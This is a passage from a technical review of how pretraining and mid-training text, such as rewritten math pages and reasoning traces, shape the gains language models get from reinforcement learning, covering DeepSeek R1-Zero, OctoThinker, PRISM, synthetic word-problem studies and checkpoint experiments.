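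Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many OpenAI answers there were, or how many of them showed any reasoning. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which reproduces the disclosure, gives DeepSeek a score of zero for explaining how it acquires data, partly because the company does not distinguish pages it crawled itself from existing public datasets.

DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the knowledge cutoff of DeepSeek-V3-Base, and OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, that September. The crawled answers therefore presumably came from earlier models such as GPT-4, which wrote tidy step-by-step solutions. Guo and colleagues observe in the supplement that models of this kind rarely reflect or backtrack. If the answers helped R1-Zero, they more likely taught its base model to work in orderly steps than to write "wait" and start again. The base model could just as well have learned to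 start again from people, for instance from forum threads in which someone spots a mistake and corrects it.

DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, for one experiment to be sure that the base model had not been trained on output from reasoning models. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce a large gain without any o1-style text in pretraining. However, the pretraining data could still have included answers from older chatbots or human writing that shows the same reasoning habits, so the experiment does not refute the broader claim that the gains depend on pretraining exposure to reasoning behaviors.

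Before R1-Zero, DeepSeek had tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited capacity. But Qwen2-Math-7B was no larger than the smaller of these models and improved a good deal, which suggests that size was not the only obstacle. Its specialized mathematical training is an obvious possible explanation, though the runs may also have differed in other ways.

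Training a model on concentrated model-written reasoning has a strong effect. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone, and it reached 47 percent on AIME 2024. Another copy, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples produced mostly with DeepSeek's own reasoning models, reached 72.6 percent with no reinforcement learning. Those examples were selected texts totaling roughly 4 billion tokens, and most were long reasoning traces. By contrast, DeepSeek-V3-Base's data contained an unknown number of OpenAI answers, which were probably much shorter and were scattered through 14.8 trillion tokens.

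To measure the effect of the model-written text, someone would have to remove it from the data, pretrain the model again and repeat the reinforcement learning. The last step is the cheapest, at about $200,000 by DeepSeek's estimate. Nobody has done the removal and pretraining, so the disclosure shows how model-written text reached R1-Zero's base model, but not how much it contributed.

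## Preparing Llama for reinforcement learning with mid-training

Mid-training lets researchers test the effect of one part of the pretraining data with less compute than repeating a full pretraining run. They train a finished base model on some billions of tokens of chosen text, then see whether the same reinforcement learning works better. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this with Llama-3.2-3B, the base model that had stalled on the Countdown game. They report in *OctoThinker* that after 220 billion tokens of mid-training, followed by reinforcement learning, it did about as well at mathematics as Qwen2.5-3B. The added text changed several things at once, though, so checking and backtracking probably account for only part of the improvement.

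### Answering before reasoning

The team first trained both base models with the same reinforcement learning setup. They used GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. The prompt contained only the word "Question", the problem and the word "Answer".

Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer, and its scores rose on problems ranging from simple word problems to competition mathematics. Llama typically began with a boxed answer (the usual way to mark a final result) and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Its scores hardly improved, and they fell on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

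With eight worked examples in the prompt, the base Llama model could work through such problems, and it solved 30 percent of GSM8K. The reinforcement learning prompt had no examples, and without them Llama put a guess in the answer box before reasoning. Nothing it wrote after the box could improve the answer, so the reward did little to encourage good reasoning. Park and colleagues saw much the same thing on Countdown.

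### Trials with 20 billion tokens

The team then mid-trained separate copies of Llama-3.2-3B on 20 billion tokens each, varied the mix of text, and repeated the reinforcement learning.

The first experiments compared two sets of mathematical web pages. FineMath-4plus contains pages selected for their usefulness in studying mathematics. MegaMath-Web-Pro contains pages that a language model has rewritten to remove clutter and put the content in a logical order. Before reinforcement learning, both sets improved Llama, and MegaMath-Web-Pro was only slightly ahead. After reinforcement learning, the copy of Llama trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro had improved a great deal, while the copy trained on FineMath-4plus had improved only marginally. The FineMath copy still boxed an answer immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

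This result is awkward for the idea that Llama mainly lacked backtracking. The rewriting prompt asks for concise text without irrelevant material, which would tend to remove false starts. The team did not count reasoning behaviors in either set, but clearer exposition seems a likelier explanation than more backtracking. (FineMath-4plus is also smaller, at 9.6 billion tokens against 13 billion, so Llama had to repeat more of it.)

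Next, the team replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and worked answers. The answers were short reasoning traces in one mix and long traces, which may include reflection and backtracking, in the other. Neither mix made much difference before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the copy trained on long traces was clearly better than one trained on web text alone, while the copy trained on short traces was not.

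That is the paper's most direct evidence for reasoning behaviors, but the long-trace copies differed from the others in other ways too. They could write up to 8,192 tokens per answer, twice the limit for the others. The long traces also came from problems more like those in the tests, and *OctoThinker* suggests that a mismatch with the tests may explain why the short traces did not help.

Long traces also made the reinforcement learning unstable. Answers suddenly ballooned and scores dropped. The team tried three remedies:

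- They made 1 percent of the mid-training mix instruction data, meaning conversations in which an assistant does what a user asks. This helped the short-trace copy after about 200 steps of reinforcement learning and made its answer lengths steadier. The long-trace copy improved after about 150 steps but still declined later.
- They used a longer prompt that described an assistant who thinks before answering. Answer length then grew more smoothly, but scores still fell late in training.
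- They raised the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps to 4,096 until step 320 and 8,192 until step 400. Training then stayed stable, and scores kept improving.

### The two-stage recipe

For the final models, the team mid-trained Llama on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate (the size of each parameter update). Nearly three quarters of this text came from MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, a collection of 74 billion tokens, so the model went through the collection about twice. The team made the collection by selecting web pages with a classifier and having Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrite them. The rest was general web text, code-related text and 5 percent questions and answers.

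They then continued from this model in three branches of 20 billion tokens each, gradually lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its value. According to the paper, lowering the rate strengthens the effect of the text used at this stage. Every branch had 55 percent MegaMath-Web-Pro, 30 percent question-and-answer data, 10 percent instruction data and 5 percent general web text. The answers were long traces in one branch, short traces in another and a mixture in the third. The team settled on 30 percent question-and-answer data after trials in which 40 percent brought little further improvement.

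Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter Llama averaged 10.6 percent on four mathematics benchmarks. The first stage of mid-training raised this to 21.7 percent. The branches then reached 23.5 percent with long traces, 25.5 percent with short traces and 27.3 percent with both.

After reinforcement learning, the long branch, which had been the weakest of the three, performed on par with Qwen2.5-3B. The other two finished slightly behind, especially on hard problems. The paper shows this comparison as training curves without a table of final scores, so it is only approximate. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, the long branch did slightly worse than the others, so very small models may benefit less from long traces.

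*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason why these models learn better. It compares the parameter change that would help with one hard problem to the changes that would help with other problems. These changes were consistently more similar in two of the mid-trained Llama models than in the original. Training on one problem should therefore help more with the others, but nobody has shown that this explains why the mid-trained models learn better.

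### Gains that tests of the base model miss

*OctoThinker* found that more mid-training can improve a model's performance after reinforcement learning even when it barely changes the base model's test scores. The team trained one copy of Llama on 100 billion tokens of MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max and saved it after 20, 70 and 100 billion. Before reinforcement learning, the 70- and 100-billion versions scored about the same on ordinary tests, and both scored well above the 20-billion version. After reinforcement learning, the 100-billion version was also better than the 70-billion one, so the last 30 billion tokens had apparently changed the model in a way the earlier tests did not detect.

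Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which fell over the course of this run and reached its minimum only at the end. The 70-billion version was therefore unfinished, unlike the 100-billion version, and that difference, rather than the extra text, might have affected how well reinforcement learning worked.

Later studies found hidden gains without this problem. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) mid-trained seven base models from four families on about 27 billion tokens each. Some versions were trained on general text, mathematics and code, and others also on reasoning traces about science. Before reinforcement learning, the science traces made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B's performance on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of expert-level science. The model scored 19.5 percent without them and 21.0 percent with them. After the same reinforcement learning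 on mathematics and code, the scores were 23.1 and 34.0 percent.

Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Both versions of Llama scored below that before reinforcement learning. They probably often failed to give a usable answer, which would have kept the test from measuring what they had learned about science. Reinforcement learning on other subjects may have taught them to finish an answer properly. IBM's Granite-3.3-8B benefited from the science traces even before reinforcement learning, scoring 29.1 percent with them and 19.0 percent without. The gap grew after reinforcement learning, to 52.9 percent against 35.5 percent.

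In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 124 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, then mid-trained it on 510 million tokens of solved logic puzzles about which floor of a tower each person lives on. The solutions included clues about "Ava's best friend" and about the person on the highest floor, but never about the best friend of the person on the highest floor. Reinforcement learning then introduced such combinations, and the test required them.

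Song and colleagues tried six versions of the mid-training, varying the number of passes over the solutions and the learning rate. The rows below are ordered from lowest to highest accuracy before reinforcement learning.

| Passes | Peak learning rate | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 1.19% | 21.79% |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 1.85% | 18.82% |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 1.86% | 24.54% |
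| 4 | 0.0002 | 2.02% | 15.15% |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 2.05% | 12.74% |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 2.09% | 12.24% |

The three versions that scored lowest before reinforcement learning were the three best afterwards. The starting scores were all so low and so close together that this near-reversal may not mean much, but they were clearly useless for choosing a model. Pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 sampled answers is correct, did not help either. The version with the highest pass@16 before reinforcement learning, 16 percent, ended up the worst of the six. This is an exception to the link that Bansal and colleagues found between pass@k before and after reinforcement learning.

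Song and colleagues also changed when the model saw the puzzle solutions. They mixed the solutions into roughly the last fifth of pretraining and again into the reinforcement learning, with no separate stage in between. After reinforcement learning, the best mixed versions beat the best staged version, including on puzzles larger than any in training. Before it, none of these mixed versions had matched the staged version's accuracy of 1.9 percent, and the one with the most puzzle text scored 1.3 percent. The mixed versions also kept training on correct solutions while they learned from rewards, so the two approaches differed in more than timing. Staged training was still more accurate at some intermediate computing budgets.

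Training reward can also be misleading. In *MidTool* (2026), a study of models learning to use software tools, base models without mid-training eventually earned nearly the same training reward as mid-trained ones, though they needed many more steps. The mid-trained models still did clearly better on separate benchmarks.

### Thoughts inserted into ordinary text

A model can score higher after reinforcement learning because it started higher, even if it gained no more from the training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) makes this distinction about its own result. Its mid-trained model was about two points ahead on a test of fixing software bugs, both before reinforcement learning and after 20 steps of it. Mid-training helped, but there was no sign that it made reinforcement learning more productive.

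An experiment at Meta allows a better comparison. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to insert "thoughts" into general and mathematical web text wherever a reasoning step seemed to be missing. They trained Llama-3-8B on 10.5 billion tokens of this text, and another copy on the same amount of raw text as a control. A further version then had an extra round of reinforcement learning on the web text. The model wrote a thought and continued the passage, and gpt-oss-120b judged whether the continuation matched the original well enough.

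All versions then had the usual reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond.

| Mid-training | Before | After | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 12.0% | 7.2 points |
| Raw text | 10.0% | 16.5% | 6.5 points |
| Text with thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% | 12.6 points |
| Text with thoughts, then the extra round | 33.9% | 38.4% | 4.5 points |

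Mid-training on raw text raised the starting score but did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning, while mid-training on text with thoughts increased both. The last version was the best model but gained the least from reinforcement learning, presumably because the extra round of training had already brought out much of the same improvement. The gain from reinforcement learning is therefore misleading as the only measure of mid-training.

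The same treatment hurt a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. It scored 90.7 percent on GSM8K before any mid-training, 82.2 percent after raw text and 63.9 percent after text with thoughts. A short extra round of reinforcement learning on web text brought it back to 89.1 percent. If Qwen's earlier training had already included plenty of good reasoning text, the inserted thoughts may have been worse than that text.

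### Training on a model's own solutions

Training on text from a stronger model can give a model new knowledge along with new habits. To avoid this, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write its own training text. They took about 7,100 questions from GSM8K and prompted the model to solve each one in up to 64 ways, based on the mathematician George Pólya's advice on problem solving. These include working backward and splitting a problem into simpler ones, which closely resemble the backward chaining and subgoal setting that Gandhi and colleagues counted. For each approach, they kept a solution that followed it well and had a correct answer. They call training on these solutions mid-training, though with a few thousand questions and worked answers it is closer to supervised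 fine-tuning.

This mid-training changed little before reinforcement learning. With 64 approaches per question, average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 11.1 to 11.5 percent, and pass@64 rose from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. Reinforcement learning then lowered the original model's pass@64 to 44.2 percent, the sharpening that Yue and colleagues had described. It raised the pass@64 of the model mid-trained on 16 approaches from 47.7 to 48.1 percent. Most of that model's final advantage of about four points therefore came from the original model's decline.

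Variety in solution approaches mattered more than the number of questions. With the total held at 7,408 solutions, training on 463 questions solved in 16 ways each led to results about 7 percent better, in relative terms, after reinforcement learning than training on 7,408 questions solved once. Reinforcement learning also led the model trained on 16 approaches to combine them more often. The share of sampled solutions using more than one approach rose from 23 percent to 57 percent, although this count used only one solution per problem from a single year of the AIME contest.

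RRV and colleagues also prepared the model with solutions that followed the chosen approaches but reached wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, it did worse on all six benchmarks than with no preparation at all. On Countdown, wrong solutions had worked as well as correct ones, perhaps because they still showed a sound search, but a wrong answer to a grade-school word problem usually means that a step was wrong. The instruct model also already wrote out its reasoning, so it had less to gain from more examples of how to begin.

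### What the added text supplied

Mid-training clearly taught Llama some mathematics, since its benchmark average doubled in the first stage of *OctoThinker*. But more mathematical text was not enough to make reinforcement learning work. FineMath-4plus covers the same subject as MegaMath-Web-Pro and was nearly as good for the base model, yet reinforcement learning still failed after Llama was mid-trained on it. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, raw web text raised the final score by less than 5 points, and text with thoughts raised it by almost 23. Some of that larger gain could still come from added knowledge, because a much stronger model wrote the thoughts and may have explained things the original pages left out.

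Answer format is harder to rule out as an explanation. Llama originally failed by answering before reasoning, and any text that puts steps before an answer might correct that, even if it never shows a mistake. The benefit of 1 percent instruction data fits this explanation. But short traces also put steps before the answer, and they helped Llama only when combined with the instruction data. Empty traces had not helped Llama on Countdown either. *OctoThinker* lists separating the format of question-and-answer data from its content as future work.

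Backtracking and checking seem to matter less here than they did on Countdown. The short branch, whose question-and-answer data contained no long traces, finished only slightly behind Qwen, so most of the gap closed without them. The puzzle solutions of Song and colleagues contain no backtracking at all. A program wrote them by ruling out floors one at a time, without ever trying a guess and giving it up. Reinforcement learning still took the best staged model from about 2 percent to nearly 25 percent on combinations it had not seen. (Its pretraining text may have shown backtracking elsewhere.)

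The evidence therefore best supports a more basic habit, working through a problem in steps before answering. Long traces appear to help further on harder problems, but they differ from short ones in length, difficulty and source as well as in how often they show a correction. A fair test would compare two sets of long traces with the same problems and answers, with the checking and backtracking edited out of one set. Gandhi and colleagues came closest, with matched sets of 8.3 million tokens, but nobody has published such a comparison with billions of tokens.

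## Varying exposure in small models trained from scratch

Mid-training experiments add text to models that have already trained on trillions of tokens, usually with no public record of what those tokens contained. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes it hard to tell which behaviors come from pretraining and which from reinforcement learning. Two groups avoided this problem by pretraining small models from scratch on text they had chosen. One was Zhang and colleagues, whose study found a possible threshold between 0.1 and 1 percent exposure. The other study, *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025), found that reinforcement learning quickly makes a model settle on one of the solution formats in its pretraining data.

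### Word problems with a known structure

Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University generated all their problems with a program. For each problem, the program first builds a graph in which every node is a quantity and every connection shows that one quantity depends on another. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. The program then turns the graph into a story, and the same graph can become a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival.

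Here is an invented two-operation problem in the same style: "Cedar Valley has 3 lions. It has 2 more elephants than lions. How many animals does it have?" A full solution defines the number of lions as L = 3, then the number of elephants as E = L + 2 = 5, and then the total as T = L + E = 8. A school version would use the same arithmetic with 3 high schools and 2 more elementary schools than high schools. Nothing in the problem states that the total is lions plus elephants, so the model has to learn such rules from other problems in the same setting.

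A second program checks every step of the model's solution against the graph. A solution counts only if the final answer is correct and every quantity appears, has the right value and depends on the right other quantities. If the model wrote that there were 4 elephants and still ended on 8, it would get no credit. This removes most of the lucky guesses that make pass@k hard to interpret in ordinary mathematics.

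The models have 100 million parameters and the same design as Qwen2.5. Zhang and colleagues pretrained each one on 10 billion tokens of these problems and their solutions, and nothing else. They then trained them with GRPO on about 200,000 problems, with six rollouts per problem.

### A second setting at four levels of exposure

For the exposure experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained four models, with school problems making up 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 percent of the text. These school problems had only two operations each. Most of the text consisted of zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, so every model could learn to write long solutions. All four models then went through the same reinforcement learning, on an even mix of zoo and school problems with 2 to 20 operations.

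At 0 and 0.1 percent exposure, reinforcement learning did not extend the model's skills to school problems, and the reward did not improve during training. At 1 and 10 percent, it extended them even to school problems with 20 operations, although the school problems in pretraining had at most two. Gains in pass@128 reached 60 points. On the longer problems, more of the correct solutions differed in structure from the zoo solutions, so the models were doing more than putting school terms into zoo solutions.

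The threshold was lower when the pretraining examples included harder problems. In another experiment, school problems again made up only 0.1 percent of pretraining, but they had from 2 to 20 operations. This time the skills transferred, even when the reinforcement learning included no school problems. The same share of very simple problems had not been enough.

Enough exposure in pretraining did not guarantee gains from reinforcement learning either. Zhang and colleagues took a model whose pretraining data included 1 percent two-operation school problems and varied the share of school problems in its reinforcement learning data. At 0 or 1 percent, the model barely improved on school problems. At 10 percent, its pass@128 on them rose by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little.

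### What the 1 percent figure can support

The experiment cannot distinguish a jump from a steep curve, both because of the tenfold gap between 0.1 and 1 percent and because the scoring makes gradual progress look abrupt. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. With 60 percent accuracy per step, pass@128 is below 1 percent. With 70 percent it is about 10 percent, and with 80 percent it is about 77 percent. More exposure could therefore improve accuracy per step steadily and still produce what looks like a threshold in the final scores.

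The flat reward at 0.1 percent shows that learning did not start in a run of this length. It might have started in a longer one, since *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can plateau before improving rapidly. Someone could test this without any new pretraining, because *Interplay-LM Context Pretrain 2*, Interplay-LM-Reasoning's public release of these models, includes the base model for each of the three non-zero shares. *Reproduction logbook*, an entry in a reproducibility challenge at ICML 2026, lists the 1 percent result as verified, but its author checked only the published figures and files and did not train any models.

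It is also unclear whether the share or the amount of text from the new setting matters, because every pretraining run had the same length. One percent of those 10 billion tokens is 100 million. A model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens would need 100 billion tokens from the new setting if the share matters, but only 100 million, or 0.001 percent of its text, if the amount matters.

The 0.1 percent share that failed comes to about 10 million tokens, slightly more than the 8.3 million tokens of rewritten web pages that made Llama match Qwen on Countdown. But Llama was a much larger model with broad pretraining, so the two amounts are not really comparable.

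The bigger problem with applying the figure to reasoning behaviors is that the school problems instead taught the vocabulary and unstated rules of a setting, such as which kinds of school count towards a total. The model with no exposure did not encounter the words for schools until reinforcement learning, so its failure is unsurprising. The experiment did not vary how often verification or backtracking appeared in the training data, so it gives no estimate of how much of either a base model needs.

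Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that transfer "requires minimal yet sufficient pre-training exposure", but in a summary for general readers they write only that a small amount of exposure helps. The weaker claim is safer because they tested only four levels of exposure and one length of reinforcement learning.

### Problems just beyond pretraining

The same team also tested how difficult the reinforcement learning problems should be. They pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, divided equally among the three settings. With 128 attempts, it could solve nearly all such problems and some with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. They then trained copies of it with reinforcement learning on four ranges of difficulty, from problems that pretraining had covered to those with 17 to 20 operations.

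Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems that pretraining had covered, regardless of which range of problems each copy of the model had trained on. Yue and colleagues found the same sharpening on standard benchmarks. But the copy trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved its pass@128 both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20. The largest pass@128 gain in the study was 42 points. Zhang and colleagues call the 11-to-14 range the model's "edge of competence" and recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails on one attempt but sometimes solves in many.

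The reward stalled when the training problems were too easy or too hard, as would happen if all six rollouts often succeeded or all six often failed. Zhang and colleagues argue that the result reconciles studies that found only sharpening with those that found expansion, because the first group used ordinary mathematics benchmarks, which resemble the pretraining text, and the second used made-up tasks, which do not.

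This experiment also bears on backtracking, though the paper does not discuss it in these terms. The generated solutions go straight from the known quantities to the answer, without false starts or corrections. The models saw nothing else in pretraining, so they had no examples of backtracking, and reinforcement learning still expanded what they could solve. Exposure to backtracking is therefore not a precondition for every gain from reinforcement learning, but it may be one for search tasks such as Countdown.

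In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues used problems with 11 to 14 operations for reinforcement learning throughout and varied the share of pretraining problems from the harder end of the 2-to-10 range. A larger share consistently improved results both before and after reinforcement learning. The paper reports no cutoff like the one for school problems. The gain from reinforcement learning was greatest at an intermediate share. When the harder problems made up 20 percent of pretraining, reinforcement learning added more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With a larger share, the model scored higher before reinforcement learning and gained less from it.

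### Dividing compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate every rollout before it can learn from it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one problem with six full-length rollouts takes as much computation as mid-training on about 20,000 tokens. They used this rate to divide a fixed compute budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, with 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent going to reinforcement learning. Both stages used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations.

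For problems in that range, 20 percent gave the best pass@1. For the hardest problems, with 15 to 20 operations, spending most of the budget on reinforcement learning after a short mid-training stage worked better. On these problems, a combination of mid-training and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points.

That advantage depended on the budget, which the team varied from the equivalent of 1 billion to 20 billion tokens of mid-training. From 8.4 billion upwards, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, although the combination was still better at pass@1. So with enough reinforcement learning, the model could reach its widest coverage of the harder problems without first seeing worked examples of them. This supports the weak claim that earlier exposure makes reinforcement learning more efficient, but counts against the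 strong claim for this kind of exposure. The base model had already mastered the basic operations, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning could have taught those too.

### Several ways of solving the same problem

Real pretraining text shows many ways of solving a problem, and reinforcement learning may favor some of them over others. Zhao and colleagues, mostly at Harvard, studied this choice in models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. All but a few of the models trained on two collections of mathematical documents and code, plus some mix of three sets of questions with model-written answers:

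- TinyGSM has 12.3 million grade-school problems, which GPT-3.5 answered with short Python functions.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million grade-school and competition problems, which Mixtral-8x7B answered with a different style of code.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems of both kinds, which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct answered in ordinary language.

Each set has a recognizable format, so the researchers could see which one a model was imitating. They trained the models with PPO on GSM8K questions, rewarding only correct answers.

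The 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets began by using all three formats. Within the first of ten passes over the questions, it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM-style code, and most of its gain in accuracy came during the switch. Over the whole run, majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers rose by about 5 percent, while pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model's behavior preserved some answers in ordinary language, led to about the same pass@1, and prevented the fall in pass@64.

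After reinforcement learning, the model sometimes favored a different format from the one the base model used most. In one mixture, the model saw OpenMathInstruct1 four times. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote 62 percent of its answers in that dataset's format and 28 percent in the TinyGSM format, but it soon switched to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. With eight repeats, the base model started with a similar split and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1 during reinforcement learning and its final accuracy was lower.

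Doubling the exposure to one format therefore reversed the outcome, although the base models' answers looked similar. The same reversal occurred with GRPO. A moderate difference in pretraining text led to a large difference after reinforcement learning, but here the extra exposure made the model worse.

Model size also changed which format won:

| Question sets in pretraining | 150 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
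|---|---|---|
| All three | TinyGSM code | Ordinary language |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | Ordinary language |
| TinyGSM and 4 × OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
| TinyGSM and 8 × OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code | – |

When the larger model had trained on all three sets, ordinary language was its rarest format before reinforcement learning and was less accurate than TinyGSM code. After reinforcement learning, the model nevertheless used ordinary language, and it scored higher than the smaller model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to reach correct answers without code. Neither a format's frequency in the base model nor its initial accuracy reliably predicted which format would become dominant.

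Zhao and colleagues also varied exposure by repeating TinyGSM one, two, four or eight times in the smaller model's pretraining mix. More repeats led to higher accuracy after reinforcement learning, and the model with eight repeats also gained the most from it, reaching almost 60 percent on GSM8K. Pass@64 also rose with the number of repeats, but reinforcement learning did not raise it further. Even the model with one repeat had seen 12.3 million examples, so these results offer little evidence about what happens when a format is rare.

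The larger models' results on MATH-500 suggest that the kind of solution matters too. None of the models were trained on competition problems during reinforcement learning. The three whose pretraining included OpenMathInstruct2 improved by about 10 points, for example from 33.4 to 43.6 percent. A model with TinyGSM alone improved by 4.8 points, and one with TinyGSM and four repeats of OpenMathInstruct1 by 4.0. Both OpenMathInstruct sets include problems based on the MATH training questions, so familiarity with the type of problem cannot explain the whole difference. The solutions in OpenMathInstruct2 came from a much stronger model and explained the steps in words, and either could have helped. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that adding mathematics-heavy text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning more than making the model four times larger did.

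## Reinforcement learning on checkpoints from different points in pretraining

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during pretraining. Applying the same reinforcement learning to a series of checkpoints shows when the model starts to benefit from it. If the ability to benefit develops gradually, each checkpoint should gain a little more than the one before, whereas if it appears suddenly, early checkpoints should gain almost nothing and later ones a great deal. Researchers have found both patterns, but their studies differ in the pretraining text, the task and what the models learned between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

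### Gains after 4 billion tokens

Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. They applied reinforcement learning directly to its checkpoints and also tested the standard pipeline of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The training questions were about 80,000 grade-school word problems modeled on GSM8K, with 32 rollouts per question. Every run continued until its scores leveled off, which reduces the risk of mistaking a slow start for a failure.

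After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2 percent of GSM8K problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18 percent. The model was still early in its training, since the usual rule for balancing model size against data calls for about 20 billion tokens at this size. By 10 billion tokens, direct reinforcement learning matched the standard pipeline on pass@1 and beat fine-tuning alone, without using any worked solutions.

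That result depended on fine-tuning with only one solution per question. With all of the roughly 23 available solutions, the standard pipeline led on pass@1, and fine-tuning alone did best on pass@8 and pass@32.

### Runs that failed between 4 and 10 billion tokens

Some of the early success was luck, because between 4 and 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint worked with some random seeds and failed with others. (A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as which answers the model samples.) The 18 percent figure comes from a successful run. In a failed run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, pass@1 barely rose and pass@32 fell. The reward on held-out problems stopped rising at 0.1, the credit for correct formatting alone. Llama stalled in much the same way on Countdown in the runs by Park and colleagues. The training rewards of the successful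 and failed runs looked nearly identical, so the failure could not be detected from them. By 10 billion tokens, success no longer depended on the seed.

When outcomes vary this much, one run per checkpoint can show a jump even if the underlying change is gradual. Suppose the chance of a successful run is 25 percent at 4 billion tokens, 50 percent at 6, 75 percent at 8 and 100 percent at 10. A team that trains once from each checkpoint might see two failures and then two successes, and conclude that RL starts to work at 8 billion tokens. Another team might also succeed at 6 billion and conclude that it starts to work there. The average over many runs at each checkpoint would show a steady rise.

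Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in models trained without reinforcement learning. They trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one accurate and one not. As the models grew, the share of accurate runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped.

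They also varied exposure to multiple-choice questions. They reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds and trained each copy on a mix of news articles and these questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the mix, most copies scored near zero because they could not answer in the required format. At 10 percent, the copies split into two groups, and above 20 percent, all of them did about as well as random guessing or better.

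The same study also found a hard minimum. In the addition task, accurate runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Readiness for reinforcement learning could work the same way, with every run failing below some minimum amount of pretraining and the odds improving beyond it. Bansal and colleagues may have observed part of the range where the odds improve. They show one good and one bad run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint but don't report the failure rate at each checkpoint, which would show whether the odds rose smoothly.

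### Harder problems and the choice of text

Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on MATH, the competition problems, where it improved the checkpoints but stayed behind the standard pipeline throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried to remedy this by pretraining two new models from scratch. One had 4 billion parameters and was trained on the same 50 billion tokens. The other still had 1 billion parameters, but its pretraining text included an extra 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning.

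The larger model scored higher before and after reinforcement learning, but its score improved no more than the smaller model's. Adding a fifth more text increased the gain substantially, and direct reinforcement learning then did as well as fine-tuning. Adding the text also takes far less computation than pretraining a model four times larger.

The extra tokens included 1.7 billion from a reproduction of MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, the dataset of rewritten web pages used in *OctoThinker*, and about 1.1 billion from solutions to MATH-style problems. The model therefore trained on problems like those in the test as well as more examples of reasoning, and the experiment cannot show which helped more.

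### A later start for OLMo 2

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that another model became ready for reinforcement learning much later in pretraining. They took checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained each one for 500 steps of reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems generated from templates. The average gain in accuracy was 0.4 points for the checkpoint at 34 billion tokens. For the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, it was 79.5 points, from a starting accuracy of 2.5 percent.

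Ordinary accuracy was a poor indicator of this change. Two checkpoints started at 3.5 percent, but one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other 55 percent.

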